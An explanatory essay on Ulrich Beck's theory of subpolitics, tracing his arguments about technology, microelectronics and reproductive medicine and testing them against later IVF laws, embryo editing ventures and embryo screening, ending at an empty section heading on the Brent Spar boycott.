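# Ulrich Beck on subpolitics: how technological decisions are made outside parliament

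## The argument of "Risk Society" (1986): why technology escapes the vote

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) calls action that shapes society from outside the official political system of parliaments, governments and parties "subpolitics" (often "sub-politics" in translation). He uses the term to explain how managers, engineers, researchers and doctors can change work, family life and the natural environment more deeply than legislators do, even though no electorate has agreed to the changes. His main statement of the idea is the last chapter of *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), published in English as *Risk Society* (1992).

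### Beck, his book and West Germany

Beck was born in Stolp, Pomerania, and grew up in Hanover. According to *Personal Data*, his official LMU Munich biography, he began a law degree in Freiburg in 1966, moved to Munich after one term to study sociology and related subjects, and researched occupations and the labour market there from 1972 to 1979. He held a chair in Bamberg when *Risk Society* appeared and one in Munich from 1992. In 2011 he sat on the German government's ethics commission on nuclear energy. His early research influenced the book, and much of its argument about technology concerns workplaces, professions and the people who control them.

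*Risikogesellschaft* sold some 60,000 copies in its first five years. Very few works of post-war social science had done as well, according to Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, the sociologists who introduced the English edition. The Times Higher Education review *Only safe in a lover's arms* attributes this success to the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, which created a demand for a theory just when Beck had one to offer. *40 Years After Chernobyl* (2026), from the German Greens' political foundation, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, goes further and says it was no coincidence that the book and the accident came in the same year. But the sociologist Emanuel Deutschmann points out in *Die neue Kalkulierbarkeit* (2026) that Beck had written down his theses well before the accident, so Chernobyl explains the book's readership better than its content.

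The book's content came out of older West German disputes. Citizens' groups were fighting the state over nuclear power stations and plants for reprocessing spent fuel. Forests were dying, and in 1985 an official expert council reported pesticide residues in breast milk. Unemployment was high, and the welfare state, which had given post-war politics much of its purpose, seemed to have reached its limits because investors responded to rising wage and benefit costs by investing less or automating. Voters were also becoming less attached to parties, and Beck cites estimates that the share of swing voters had risen from about 10 percent in 1963 to between 20 and 40 percent.

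In the preface, Beck calls the book "projective social theory - without any methodological safeguards" and says that it does not follow the lines of empirical research. He compares himself to an observer in the early nineteenth century who looks for the outline of the industrial age behind a fading feudal order. His claims about politics and technology are therefore about where they are heading, and he supports them with examples and other scholars' studies.

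### Risk society and reflexive modernization

A risk society, in Beck's sense, is a society whose central conflicts concern dangers that its own industry and science produce. In the industrial society that Karl Marx and Max Weber described, people quarrelled mainly over the distribution of wealth. Where hunger has receded, they begin to quarrel over hazards as well. Beck recognised that risk is old, but the risk Columbus took was personal, and anyone could smell the filth of a medieval city. People cannot sense radiation or chemical residues in food, so they depend on experts to learn that they are in danger. Such hazards cross borders and can harm people born long after an accident, and no private insurer covers a nuclear power station. Beck thought that West Germany was not yet a risk society but had been turning into one since the early 1970s at the latest.

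Beck's claim that need is hierarchical while smog is democratic has aged badly. Deutschmann replies that smog is just as hierarchical. Studies repeatedly find more air pollution where poorer households and migrant minorities live, and at Chernobyl the workers who built the concrete shell over the reactor took by far the greatest risks. Beck did accept that exposure partly follows class, though he expected the risks to reach the rich eventually. This criticism doesn't undermine his argument about subpolitics, because that argument is about who takes part in a decision and doesn't require everyone to suffer equally from it.

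Reflexive modernization is Beck's name for the process in which the results of modern society's success change it and call it into question. He argues that modernization is now breaking up industrial society, with its fixed classes, nuclear family, factory work and trust in science, just as it broke up feudal society in the nineteenth century. This does not require a revolution. Industrial society leaves the scene, he writes, "on the tip-toes of normality, via the back stairs of side effects". These side effects are social consequences that the people deciding on a technology neither aim at nor answer for.

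He also holds that industrial society was only ever half modern, because it proclaimed universal principles but withheld them from some areas of life. Democracy is his chief example.

### The voter and the economic actor

In Beck's account, industrial society gives each person two roles. As a *citoyen*, or citizen, a person votes, joins parties and may expect that nobody exercises power without the consent of the governed. As a *bourgeois*, the same person works, invests and trades for private ends. Only the citizen's activity counts as politics. The freedom to invest and the freedom of science limit parliament's control over business and research, which count as non-politics.

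Managers and researchers usually aim to sell products or solve problems in their field, not to change society, but their decisions also rearrange everyday life for people who had no part in them. A government would need a bill, a debate and a majority to move half the country's clerks into other work, but a few hundred firms can bring about much the same result by buying the same office equipment.

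Two beliefs made this division acceptable. People equated technical progress with social progress, so they expected to welcome the outcome. They also assumed that technology follows its own necessities, which left nothing to vote on. "Progress replaces voting", Beck writes. He describes faith in progress as a kind of advance consent to goals and consequences that nobody has named.

In West Germany this faith had a material basis. During the post-war boom, new machines and rising productivity visibly rebuilt the country and made former luxuries affordable for ordinary people. Trade unions and employers shared the consensus. They bargained hard over what both called the social consequences of technology, such as lost skills, transfers and threats to health, but took it for granted that the technology itself would come. Calling these harms "social consequences" made them secondary problems of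 particular groups, to be dealt with afterwards, and kept the choice of technology out of the bargaining. Sociologists had largely lost sight of the consensus as well, although Max Weber and Thorstein Veblen had shown decades earlier how far economic life depends on cultural norms. Beck argues that they overlooked it because those norms hardly changed between the war and the 1960s, and researchers do not notice a variable that stays constant.

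Lash and Wynne warn against reading the absence of protest as consent. Fieldwork often finds that people never thought well of a technology or the institutions in charge of it, but kept quiet because they saw no way to influence either. Their example is sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, whose land received radioactive caesium from Chernobyl. Many suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, but were reluctant to say so because their relatives and neighbours worked there. On this evidence, part of what Beck calls faith in progress was probably resignation. If so, the democratic deficit he describes is older and somewhat worse than he suggests.

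### A third thing between politics and non-politics

Beck argues that the division lasted as long as two conditions were met. First, obvious class inequality gave politicians a large task, building the welfare state, and made politics look like the place where people decide how society changes. Second, technical change stayed small enough for governments to manage its effects and for a rising standard of living to justify them. He thinks both conditions became doubtful in all Western industrial states from the 1970s on. The welfare state was largely built and no longer inspired people, and markets and pollutants had spread beyond the control of national governments. Microelectronics, nuclear reactors and human genetics gave firms and laboratories the means to remake employment, nature and the family.

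Once an investment plan can do that, it makes little sense to call it non-political, but it is not politics either, because no parliament has to approve it. Beck calls such techno-economic action a third entity, a subpolitics, and defines it as one in which the scope of the social changes "varies inversely with their legitimation". Legitimation means the justification of a decision by consent, law or public argument.

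The formula summarizes a historical argument, and Beck measures neither quantity in it. Modest improvements in production needed little justification, and higher wages and cheaper goods provided plenty. A technology that changes the basis of family life or puts whole regions at risk needs far more, but by the time such technologies arrive, the hazards of earlier ones have destroyed much of the public's trust in progress. Because no democratic procedure has replaced that trust, the largest changes have the weakest justification.

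Beck adds that the loss of trust does not slow the technology down, but his own chapter contains evidence against this claim. He reports that scientific confirmation of the cancer risk from formaldehyde threatened to bring down the existing policy on chemicals, and that disputes over nuclear plants were by then regularly going through the courts, with nobody able to say how long they would last.

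Those court cases are subpolitics too, because Beck uses the word in two senses. Techno-economic subpolitics consists of decisions by firms, laboratories and clinics that change how people live without democratic consent. Cultural subpolitics is the influence that courts, media, citizens' groups, social movements and people's private life choices exert outside parliament. In the Danish text *Politik i det refleksive moderne*, the sociologists Boris Holzer and Mads P. Sørensen call the concept Janus-headed, with a "passive" form, where nobody debates the alternatives, and an "active" form, where people raise alternatives and fight over them. Both forms occur outside the representative institutions of the state, which is how *Rethinking subpolitics* (Holzer and Sørensen 2003) defines the term. Beck understands politics broadly, as the creation and change of living conditions, so a company's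 decisions can count as political. According to Holzer and Sørensen, he calls them subpolitics rather than politics because companies do not have to justify them through democratic procedures.

### Who decides and who answers

Beck considers the objection that firms may derive legitimacy from voters, since parliaments write the laws under which firms invest and governments pay for much research. He answers it by tracing the order in which things happen.

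The sequence begins inside a firm, which has an advantage over the state because it decides freely on its investments and holds a monopoly on the application of technology. Competition forces it to plan in secret. Members of parliament therefore hear of a new technology only after the firm has committed itself, and they do not vote on whether anyone should develop or use it. At most they vote on subsidies, which are justified by the country's economic future and jobs. By then the investment has to earn money, so anyone who points to side effects threatens capital and jobs, and with them the government's own economic policy. The effects are also still hard to assess, which makes it easier to put the question off. Beck cites the political scientist Martin Jänicke's summary of the delay, which is that today's industrial problems go back to yesterday's investments and the innovations of the day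 before, while counter-measures come tomorrow at the earliest and may work the day after that.

Firms make the primary decisions about technology but do not answer for the side effects. Politicians have to answer to voters for those effects and defend choices they did not make. The firms' authority over technology rests on what Beck calls "borrowed legitimacy", which politicians must renew each time the public grows uneasy. High unemployment makes the politicians' position worse, because the more a government needs investment, the less freely it can question what firms invest in.

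This partly answers the objection, since it shows that parliamentary control is late and indirect, not that it is missing. The account also fits some technologies better than others. It fits nuclear power rather poorly, though that was the dispute West Germans had most in mind. Public authorities licensed the reactors and decided whether and where they could be built, so the government knew of these decisions beforehand. The protesters faced the state directly, while employers and unions looked on.

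Beck also relies on the idea that nobody can know the consequences beforehand. Deutschmann disputes this for many of today's dangers. He argues that anyone can project the buildup of greenhouse gases, but people don't do the calculations they could. Companies focus on the next quarter's profits and politicians on the next election, and a firm that counted its long-term damage would risk being driven out of business by competitors. If he is right, ignorance is less of an excuse than Beck supposed. The division of responsibility that Beck describes would then matter more, because it gives those who could do the calculations little reason to try.

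### Microelectronics

The microprocessors and small computers that were entering factories, offices and banks when Beck wrote fit the sequence best. He treats them at greater length than any other case outside medicine. Public debate about them centred on employment, especially whether the machines would destroy more jobs than they created and which skills would lose their value. Beck found this question too narrow. Researchers who asked it treated the firm, the department and the industrial sector as fixed, so they missed changes in these units themselves and often concluded reassuringly that jobs and skills would change within an expected range.

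His argument about those units starts from the fact that a programmable controller determines much less about how work is organized than an assembly line, which fixes in advance where workers stand and how fast they move. Somebody has to enter the controller's purpose, and the same equipment can serve a strict hierarchy or a loose network of small workshops. Labour and production can also vary independently of each other. Managers therefore have to know what kind of organization they want before they can make full use of the machines. Beck concludes that microelectronics "refutes technically the myth of technological determinism", the belief that technology develops by its own logic and determines the shape of society. Managers can no longer defend a chain of command by pointing to technical constraints.

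Beck's everyday example was the cash machine. A bank that installs one gets its customers to do the work of paid tellers for free, in return for access to their accounts at any hour. Studies of job losses miss this new labour. He expected something similar inside companies, where management could reorganise the links between departments, plants and clients without changing any job descriptions. This would bypass the trade unions, whose bargaining concerned jobs. Electronic monitoring of results could replace supervision by a visible boss, concentrating authority at the top even as work spread across many small units. He predicted that employees and managers would come to fight over who receives information, about whom, and in what order. Beck himself claims only that these are "semi-empirical trend forecasts".

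The point about choice matters more to the theory of subpolitics than the forecasts do. If several ways of organizing production are technically possible and affect workers, customers and neighbours differently, a manager who picks one has made a decision that others can question. Beck expects firms to face pressure to justify such decisions, much as governments do.

This argument leaves managers able to blame the market for their methods, though not the technology. Beck himself writes that the pursuit of profit forces companies away from giant, hierarchical organizations, and programmable controllers do not free a company from competition. He answers that markets have begun to respond to public accusation, so a company that cannot justify its methods loses customers. The chemical industry was already buying full-page advertisements to reply to its critics. Beck concedes that in the mid-1980s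 this pressure was at most beginning to form. With unemployment high, a firm that promised an economic recovery seldom had to explain much else.

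## Reproductive medicine and genetics: Beck's extreme case and what followed

Beck used medicine as his extreme case of subpolitics because it changes birth, illness and death without needing agreement from anyone outside the profession. He thought doctors met far less resistance than companies buying microprocessors, which had to deal with unions, customers and competitors.

Much of what troubles Beck about medicine follows from its success, above all the fact that diagnosis has advanced faster than treatment. By his figures, acute illness caused 40 percent of deaths at the start of the twentieth century but only 1 percent in 1980, while the share of patients who died of chronic illness rose from 46 to over 80 percent. Doctors can now detect many conditions that they cannot cure and, without anyone ever having proposed it as a policy, they hand the patients back to families, schools and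 employers who are unprepared for the task.

### In vitro fertilization and the questions it opened

His main example is in vitro fertilization (IVF), then a new treatment. Beck takes his description from the sociologist Wolfgang van den Daele. Doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs mature in one cycle, remove the eggs in an operation and place them in a solution with sperm. They let the embryos grow to four to eight cells and transfer those that seem to be developing normally to the uterus. The first 48 to 72 hours of human development therefore take place in a laboratory instead of the Fallopian tube.

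Clinics introduced IVF for infertile women, and in the mid-1980s most clinics treated only married couples. Beck found this restriction outdated, but he also thought nobody could foresee the consequences of lifting it. Without it, single women could become mothers with sperm from an anonymous donor. Divorce had long left mothers to bring up children alone, but planning to have a child without a father was new, and questions about the child's descent, maintenance and inheritance were unsettled.

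Embryos outside the body raised harder questions. Somebody has to decide which of them look normal enough to transfer. Clinics can freeze and store the others, and perhaps one day sell them. Researchers in embryology, immunology and pharmacology had long wanted such material. An embryo could also be split into identical twins, which could be used to determine the sex or diagnose a disease. Beck quotes the phrase "quality control of embryos", remarks that it is difficult to write, and asks who will carry out this control, by what right and to what standard. In a note he repeats van den Daele's list of more distant possibilities, still fantasy in van den Daele's view, such as clones and chimeras (organisms that mix human cells with those of another species). Another note deals with prenatal diagnosis and surgery on the fetus. An operation that helps the child may endanger the mother, so treatment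 can bring their interests into conflict while they still share a body.

Beck thought philosophers had already discussed many of these problems competently. He wanted to know how clinics could create the problems first and leave the public to debate them afterwards. He reports more than seventy IVF births in Germany from 1978 to 1982, and over 500, with more than 600 children, by early 1984. (The earlier figure looks too high, since West Germany's first IVF birth was only in 1982, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) Expert commissions around the world were still writing their reports, and the clinics had long waiting lists.

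### The clinic as a centre of power

Beck considers it a mistake to treat reproductive medicine and genetics as a question of scientific ethics alone. That would be like reducing the power of a monarchy to the morals of the royal family. Even conscientious doctors can hold power that nobody voted to give them.

He traces this power to the way doctors organized their profession around 1900. They control the research that produces new treatments, decide what students learn, and apply the results in institutions they run. Other occupations lack at least one of these powers. Nurses and social workers do not control research in their fields, social scientists rarely get to apply their findings, and engineers apply theirs in companies that set the standards for them. In the clinic, doctors can develop a treatment, teach it and try it on patients with little outside supervision.

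Beck describes medicine as "its own parliament and its own government" in matters of medical progress because a clinic decides on a new treatment and carries it out in one step. By contrast, when a parliament passes a law, an administration carries it out, often years later, which leaves time for objections and corrections. Even the courts depend on doctors, because a judge in a malpractice case needs them to explain what proper treatment would have been.

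The result is a policy of the fait accompli, in which doctors change practice before anyone outside medicine can debate it. Warnings about the effects on families were speculation until the first IVF children were born, and doctors could treat them as such, but by then it was too late for warnings. Beck compares this to a state that debates its laws only after they take effect.

Doctors also supply the terms in which others have to discuss their work. Advances in heart and brain surgery made it necessary to decide whether a person is dead when the brain has failed but the heart still beats, or beats only with the help of a machine. Legislators and judges may make the final decision, but they have to base it on medical diagnoses. Beck thought IVF and genetics would raise similar questions about the beginning of life, which would also have to be settled in medical terms.

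Even so, the individual doctor is not powerful. Hospitals can dismiss salaried researchers in human genetics like any other employees, and these researchers advance their careers by solving problems that their colleagues recognize, regardless of the social consequences. Beck argues that in politics, influence and awareness of what one is doing can at least in theory go together, but in subpolitics they systematically diverge. A small group of geneticists can transform family life without planning to and without gaining any influence over society.

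Beck says little about the patients beyond mentioning their wish for children and their waiting lists. When he writes that medicine revolutionizes people's lives without their consent, he means the public as a whole. Each couple in an IVF clinic had consented, and most had asked for the treatment. His argument still holds, because their consent can't cover effects on family law or on people not yet born. But the patients' consent helps explain why the public tolerated a practice it had never voted on.

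### What the legislatures did

Beck was writing while governments were preparing to act. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. In 1984 West Germany set up a commission on IVF, embryo transfer and gene therapy under the jurist Ernst Benda. The Bundestag also appointed an inquiry commission on gene technology that year, with equal numbers of members of parliament and experts, and it reported in 1987. Both countries passed laws in 1990.

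Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act put the clinics under a licensing body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which started work in 1991. The HFEA regulates IVF clinics, licenses research on embryos and rules on disputed practices such as selecting embryos by sex, according to the Vienna political scientist Herbert Gottweis in *Participation and the New Governance of Life* (2008). Half its board members, including the chair and deputy chair, must be lay people. Germany relied on criminal law instead. Its Embryo Protection Act bans research on embryos and makes it a crime to clone human beings, create chimeras from human embryos or alter the human germ line, the genes that people pass on to their children.

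With IVF, events followed the order Beck described. The German and British laws both came twelve years after the first IVF birth, in Britain in 1978, and by then a parliament could regulate the treatment but hardly ask whether it should exist. The German Act contradicts his more general claim that politics necessarily lags behind, because the Bundestag outlawed clones and chimeras, both on the list of fantasies in his own note, before any clinic could offer them. The British law weakens his argument that medicine is its own parliament, because doctors who need a licence from a board with a lay chair are no longer governed only by their own profession.

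The commissions are weaker evidence against Beck than the laws. In the 1999 essay *Genetic Engineering, Scientific-Industrial Revolution and Democratic Imagination*, Gottweis praises the Bundestag's inquiry as an imaginative use of democratic instruments, but finds that such bodies had few tangible effects. Their debates were lively, but others, often officials following administrative routine, made the decisions without regard to them. Because these officials worked for the state rather than for a clinic or a company, Beck's theory of the medical profession doesn't explain this failure of democracy.

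### The Paganini project

Between 2004 and 2007 Paganini (Participatory Governance and Institutional Innovation), an EU-funded project coordinated by Gottweis, examined whether disputes over life and health had produced new ways of governing in Europe. The researchers' case studies covered human embryonic stem cell research, genetic testing, genetically modified (GM) crops and the cattle disease BSE in Britain, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands and at EU level. They looked at formal public consultations and at what they called new political spaces, places outside the traditional institutions where people make political decisions. This is close to Beck's subject, although Gottweis does not cite him and the project did not test his theory.

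Gottweis answers the question with "yes and no". Governments had created ethics councils and advisory bodies, and officials who had talked about risks and benefits in the 1980s now also talked about ethics. But parliaments, courts and legal bans proved unexpectedly durable. The nation-state had become more important in stem cell research because each country set its own rules on what work was permitted. Beck had expected official politics to lose its central place, but it largely kept that place in decisions about embryos.

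Governments did not share much of their power with the public either. They mostly kept research funding, patents and health care regulation out of public consultations. Organizers of formal consultations preferred ordinary citizens without firm views to people already campaigning on the issue. In Britain, opponents of GM crops had turned technical hearings on seed registration into a political debate, and the government then set up a consultation called "GM Nation", partly as an alternative. Germany's chancellor created a National Ethics Council in 2001 while a parliamentary commission was already studying the same questions. Critics saw the council as a puppet body, and within about six months it recommended allowing the import of embryonic stem cells.

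The contrast between GM crops and prenatal diagnosis is the most relevant to Beck's case. When GM crops reached the European market in 1996, the British government had just admitted, after years of reassurance, that BSE had probably infected people. Supermarket chains boycotted the new products, several governments banned them, and some courts refused to convict activists who had destroyed test fields. By 1998, EU approvals had stopped. Prenatal diagnosis had also met fierce opposition in the 1980s. German feminists and disability groups attacked it as a new eugenics, and the militant group Rote Zora broke into laboratories and published papers it had taken. Twenty years later, prenatal diagnosis was a routine part of antenatal care, governed mainly by the medical profession. Gottweis observes that people argue less about a practice as it becomes more widespread.

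He explains the calm by saying that many critics did not want to reopen the dispute over abortion. Beck's account of the clinic suggests another reason, which is that patients encounter a test one at a time, in private and on a doctor's advice, whereas shoppers can refuse a product together and retailers notice at once. Four case studies cannot establish this explanation, but they fit Beck's claim that medicine is unusually well protected from outside pressure.

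### Edited embryos

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* (2026), a court later revealed that there was a third child, and He Jiankui was fined three million yuan and spent three years in prison. No one has produced a clearer fait accompli in this field, but it did not bring him the impunity that Beck's theory would predict. It did change the argument about embryo editing. The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told the magazine that some people now treat the girls' birth, with no reported problems since, as a sign that the technique is safe.

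Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains why it is still hard to find out in advance whether embryo editing is safe. CRISPR often changes only some of an embryo's cells, or changes them in different ways, which biologists call mosaicism. Doctors can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, and those cells may not match the rest. Beck's remark that the effects of IVF could be studied only after its use therefore applies to embryo editing too, and any mistake would pass to later generations.

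Several American companies nevertheless want to develop the technique. Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million. According to Fortune (2025), its investors include Brian Armstrong, who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. The Independent also names Altman himself as a backer. A reporter told KQED that Preventive's executives had privately discussed a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. The founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said that the company would not bring a baby to term until preclinical research had shown the technology to be safe.

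The entrepreneur Cathy Tie went public earlier, in the summer of 2025, with Manhattan Project, the first company to announce openly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". The company closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. In September, Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the new company was testing its method on cells and hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

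With embryo editing, the law came first. For about a decade, Congress has attached a roughly hundred-word paragraph to the annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical study with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Fortune counts 70 countries that prohibit embryo editing or block it through funding rules. In the same article, the fertility lawyer Rich Vaughn says that technology "will always outpace the law". This is close to Beck's view, but embryo editing is a poor example of it.

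The American rule has weak points, though. Congress has to renew it every year, and Tie's first company campaigned to have it revised. It also applies only within the United States. Undark cites a Wall Street Journal report that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates for its experiments. The co-founder of another company, Bootstrap Bio, has spoken of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical studies.

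Congress has refused for three decades to fund laboratory research that creates or destroys embryos, but it has not banned such work. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing single-cell embryos with a more precise method that does not cut both strands of the DNA. Most of the embryos were still mosaics, and the team called any clinical use premature. Scientific American lists Genomic Prediction, a company that tests IVF embryos, among the team's funders. Beck sees money as one of the few means of influence governments have, and by withholding it Congress has left private funders with more say over what researchers try. Universities usually put the work through ethical review, though no law requires it. The biologist Alexis Komor describes the remaining restraint as a "gentleman's agreement", which she thinks the Columbia team may have broken.

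Another limit comes from the Broad Institute, a patent holder that licenses the newer editing tools but forbids licensees to use them to change the human germ line. This is also subpolitics, since a research institute decides by contract what companies may do with human heredity, though in this case the decision restrains the technology.

Two parts of Beck's account are out of date. He described a profession that acts as one. But in 2025 the leaders of three societies for gene and cell therapy wrote that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade", while Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a meeting in Berkeley that one to two years might be enough. Beck also thought that geneticists changed society without meaning to, but the physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded Genomic Prediction, predicted at the Berkeley meeting that historians would remember the event as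 part of the moment when "humans seized control of their own evolution". Bootstrap Bio advertises genes for height and intelligence.

There are commercial reasons for these ambitions. Parents who risk passing on a serious disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 inherited disorders, reported by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples for whom this would not work. A company that wants a larger market therefore has to offer something other than preventing these diseases. Founders and investors also appeal to public opinion. Armstrong cited polling by the Pew Research Center when he announced his interest in investing, and Berry showed the Berkeley meeting a 2020 Pew survey with similar results. In all 20 countries that survey covered, most respondents favoured gene editing to treat a baby's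 serious disease, but in 16 of them most also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

### Embryo screening

Companies already sell selection among unedited embryos, and the business could grow much larger, since IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, or 2.6 percent of the total. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for some 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, eye colour and even intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) names the investor Peter Thiel's Founders Fund as a backer. It reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, but that this estimate does not prove any real benefit and that professional organizations question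 its accuracy.

Embryo testing is the quality control that Beck found difficult to write about. He asked who sets the standard, and the answer differs by country. In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) rules on contested uses of embryo testing. In the United States, the spending rule covers only edited embryos, so parents can buy a prediction of their future child's intelligence from any company that sells one.

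## From diagnosis to remedy: "The Reinvention of Politics" and its critics

Beck ends *Risk Society* with three possible futures. Governments can carry on as before, parliaments can extend their control to technology, or power can stay spread over many centres that check and criticise one another. He prefers the third, which he calls differential politics.

### Carrying on, or voting on technology

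Beck thought most countries would probably carry on as before. Politicians and scientists of every camp favoured this, and they had respectable reasons. Two centuries of protest had never stopped industrial progress, and unemployment and foreign competition left little room for experiments. These politicians and scientists also expected later technology to deal with present hazards.

He objected that a government that leaves technology to investors cannot act when voters demand a remedy, as West German governments had found over catalytic converters and motorway speed limits. Beck feared that voters who watched such helplessness for long enough would lose patience with democracy and call for a "strong hand", and he reminded readers of Germany's past. He also thought regulation would meet less resistance than governments assumed. Higher welfare costs burden every employer, but a rule against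 a pollutant costs some firms money and opens a market to others, so a government willing to regulate can find allies in business.

Supporters of parliamentary control wanted a debate before firms and laboratories committed themselves. Some proposed "modernization parliaments", in which experts from several disciplines would examine and approve plans. Others wanted an ecological version of the welfare state, with new agencies and an insurance scheme for people whose health had suffered from pollution. The law would spare these people the difficulty of proving what had made them ill.

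Beck shared the aim but expected such plans to create bureaucratic obstacles to research and automation and to give scientific experts too much authority. His deeper objection is that they assume a centre from which someone can steer society, and modern society has none. This is a good argument against a parliament that approves inventions, but a weaker one against the insurance scheme, which needs only a fund and a change in the rules of evidence.

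### Medicine against medicine

Beck wanted strong, independent courts and media for differential politics, but he did not think they would be enough. Outsiders often lack the technical knowledge to recognise a risk or a safer method, so some critics have to come from inside. He wanted the law to protect dissenting assessments, alternative professional practice and open discussion of consequences within organizations. Engineers should be free to report the risks they see and help to produce. He compared this right to criticise one's own profession or employer to the right to strike. Outsiders can judge what is coming out of the laboratories only when "medicine opposes medicine" and nuclear physics opposes nuclear physics.

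Researchers would also have to argue about risky steps in front of people from other disciplines before taking them. Beck admits that nobody had yet worked out what form such meetings should take. Parliament would set the legal framework, protect existing rights and look for consensus, while most new ideas would come from elsewhere.

Beck does not explain what happens when the critics are right and the firm carries on anyway. A protected engineer can warn the public but cannot stop production. The official political system has to order the halt, and it also has to pass the law that protects the engineer. Beck's remedy therefore needs a more capable state than his diagnosis suggests he can count on.

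### How democracy weakens parliaments

Cultural subpolitics was already growing without such a law. Beck regards it as a product of democracy's success. Once people have secured a free press, independent courts and the right to protest, they use them, often against the government. Beck sees a minister's inability to push a project through as a sign that citizens have learned to take part, even if it makes the minister look weak. In his view, voters who expect an elected leader to control everything are asking for a dictatorship with elections. He calls citizens' action groups and protest movements "forms of experimental democracy".

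Subpolitics also includes private life. People had changed marriage, the family and the roles of men and women without any legislation, and a legislature had neither the right nor the means to make them return to the old arrangements.

Everyone can use these freedoms, including people who want to restrict them. In *Nalézání politična*, the Czech text of a lecture he gave in Prague in 1995, Beck (1996) says that all political camps can use the questioning of old foundations. His example is Germany, where campaigners for a stronger state wanted wider powers to tap telephones and a weaker separation between the police and the secret services.

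The lecture adds a reason why elections control technology badly. A defeated minority can accept a decision partly because the next government may reverse it. Decisions about nuclear power are very hard to reverse, and their consequences bind generations who had no vote.

### Changing the rules

*Die Erfindung des Politischen* appeared in 1993, after the collapse of the communist states of eastern Europe, and in English in 1997 as *The Reinvention of Politics*. Its emphasis shifts to participation. In a 1994 English essay with the same title, Beck defined subpolitics as "shaping society from below". The participants include professions, technical staff, managers, skilled workers and citizens' initiatives, and individuals compete with these groups for influence. Beck, who in 1986 had presented managers mainly as people who changed society without answering for it, now lists them alongside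 the citizens who might protest against them.

In *Izumitev političnega*, the Slovene translation of the book's seventh chapter, Beck also distinguishes politics that follows the rules from politics that changes them. He compares this to the card game skat, where players can be brilliant or unorthodox and still be playing skat, but some may instead try to introduce new rules in the middle of a hand while the others play on and complain. Parties that compete over growth, jobs and welfare are following the rules of the nation state, while people who dispute who may decide, and by what procedure, are trying to change them.

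Both kinds occur inside and outside the political system. Experts who apply the accepted standards of their field follow rules, while a profession that fights over those standards may change them. Beck does not mean the distinction as praise, and one of his examples is rather sinister. After the Cold War, the German army kept its name and appearance while changing from a national defence force into one for use around the world. He compares this to builders who preserve the front of a house and replace everything behind it. Governments can set a new course this way with almost no public justification, much as he had accused doctors of doing.

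### Divided professions and private eugenics

In the 1993 book, Beck develops the idea that medicine should oppose medicine into a theory of the professions. An occupation gives its members some protection from their employers and a say in how they do their work. As long as the members agree, outsiders can do little but accept their judgement. Once rival experts offer worked-out alternatives, and can build careers and markets on them, no single course is technically necessary and somebody has to choose. Environmental questions and feminist criticism were dividing professions in this way.

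Beck quotes the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim as evidence. German human geneticists were arguing, sometimes bitterly, over whether to drop the age threshold for prenatal diagnosis, and leading members of the field had begun talking to self-help groups. There was hardly any such debate in reproductive technology. She suggests the profession had already split over infertility into a technical and a psychosomatic camp. This is awkward for Beck, because a profession that splits into camps may argue less than before.

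Beck also expected the economy to divide. An environmental conflict stays deadlocked while the polluting industry faces only its victims, but starts to ease once engineers, lawyers and companies find that they can make a living from solutions. He considers the objection that a recession would end this, and replies that the objection loses force once part of the economy earns its money from repairing the damage.

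The chapter is gloomier about genetics than *Risk Society*, and it moves the decision from the clinic to the family. Prospective parents, advised by a genetic counsellor, would select their children's traits and so collectively shape the population, which no dictator had been able to do. Beck called this private eugenics and predicted that it would spread almost without resistance because it happens in private. He thought the limits of research protected people from it better than morality or law did. His prediction fits American embryo screening quite well but fits embryo editing badly, since Germany had already outlawed it.

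### Beck against himself

Beck opens the seventh chapter with three objections to his own theory. First, if everything is political, the word "political" no longer distinguishes anything. Second, subpolitics may stop where matters become serious, at military force, foreign policy, growth and unemployment, so that praising it amounts to obedience in advance. Third, it may last only as long as the state supports it with law and money, in which case a theorist should ask how to revive the political centre.

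Beck uses the distinction about rules to answer the worry that everything becomes political. It helps, because most decisions at work or at home change no rules. But it does not match his 1986 definition of politics as whatever shapes living conditions. Under that definition, a large investment that transforms a town is political even if it changes no rule about who decides.

Beck has less to say about hard power. He asks whether an army really belongs to the essence of the state. But in his own account of the German army, governments changed the rules and citizens hardly appear, so the objection stands on military matters.

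His reply on law and money is more substantial. He expects the state to shed some tasks and take on others. Following the political scientist Carl Böhret, he would let people who can organise and bargain for themselves negotiate the matters that affect them, within a framework set by the state. The state would keep the matters in which those affected cannot do so, such as the interests of the unborn, the protection of nature and slowly developing catastrophes. This concedes a good deal, because the dangers with which *Risk Society* began are mostly of the kind that Böhret assigns to the state.

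### The Brent Spar boycott

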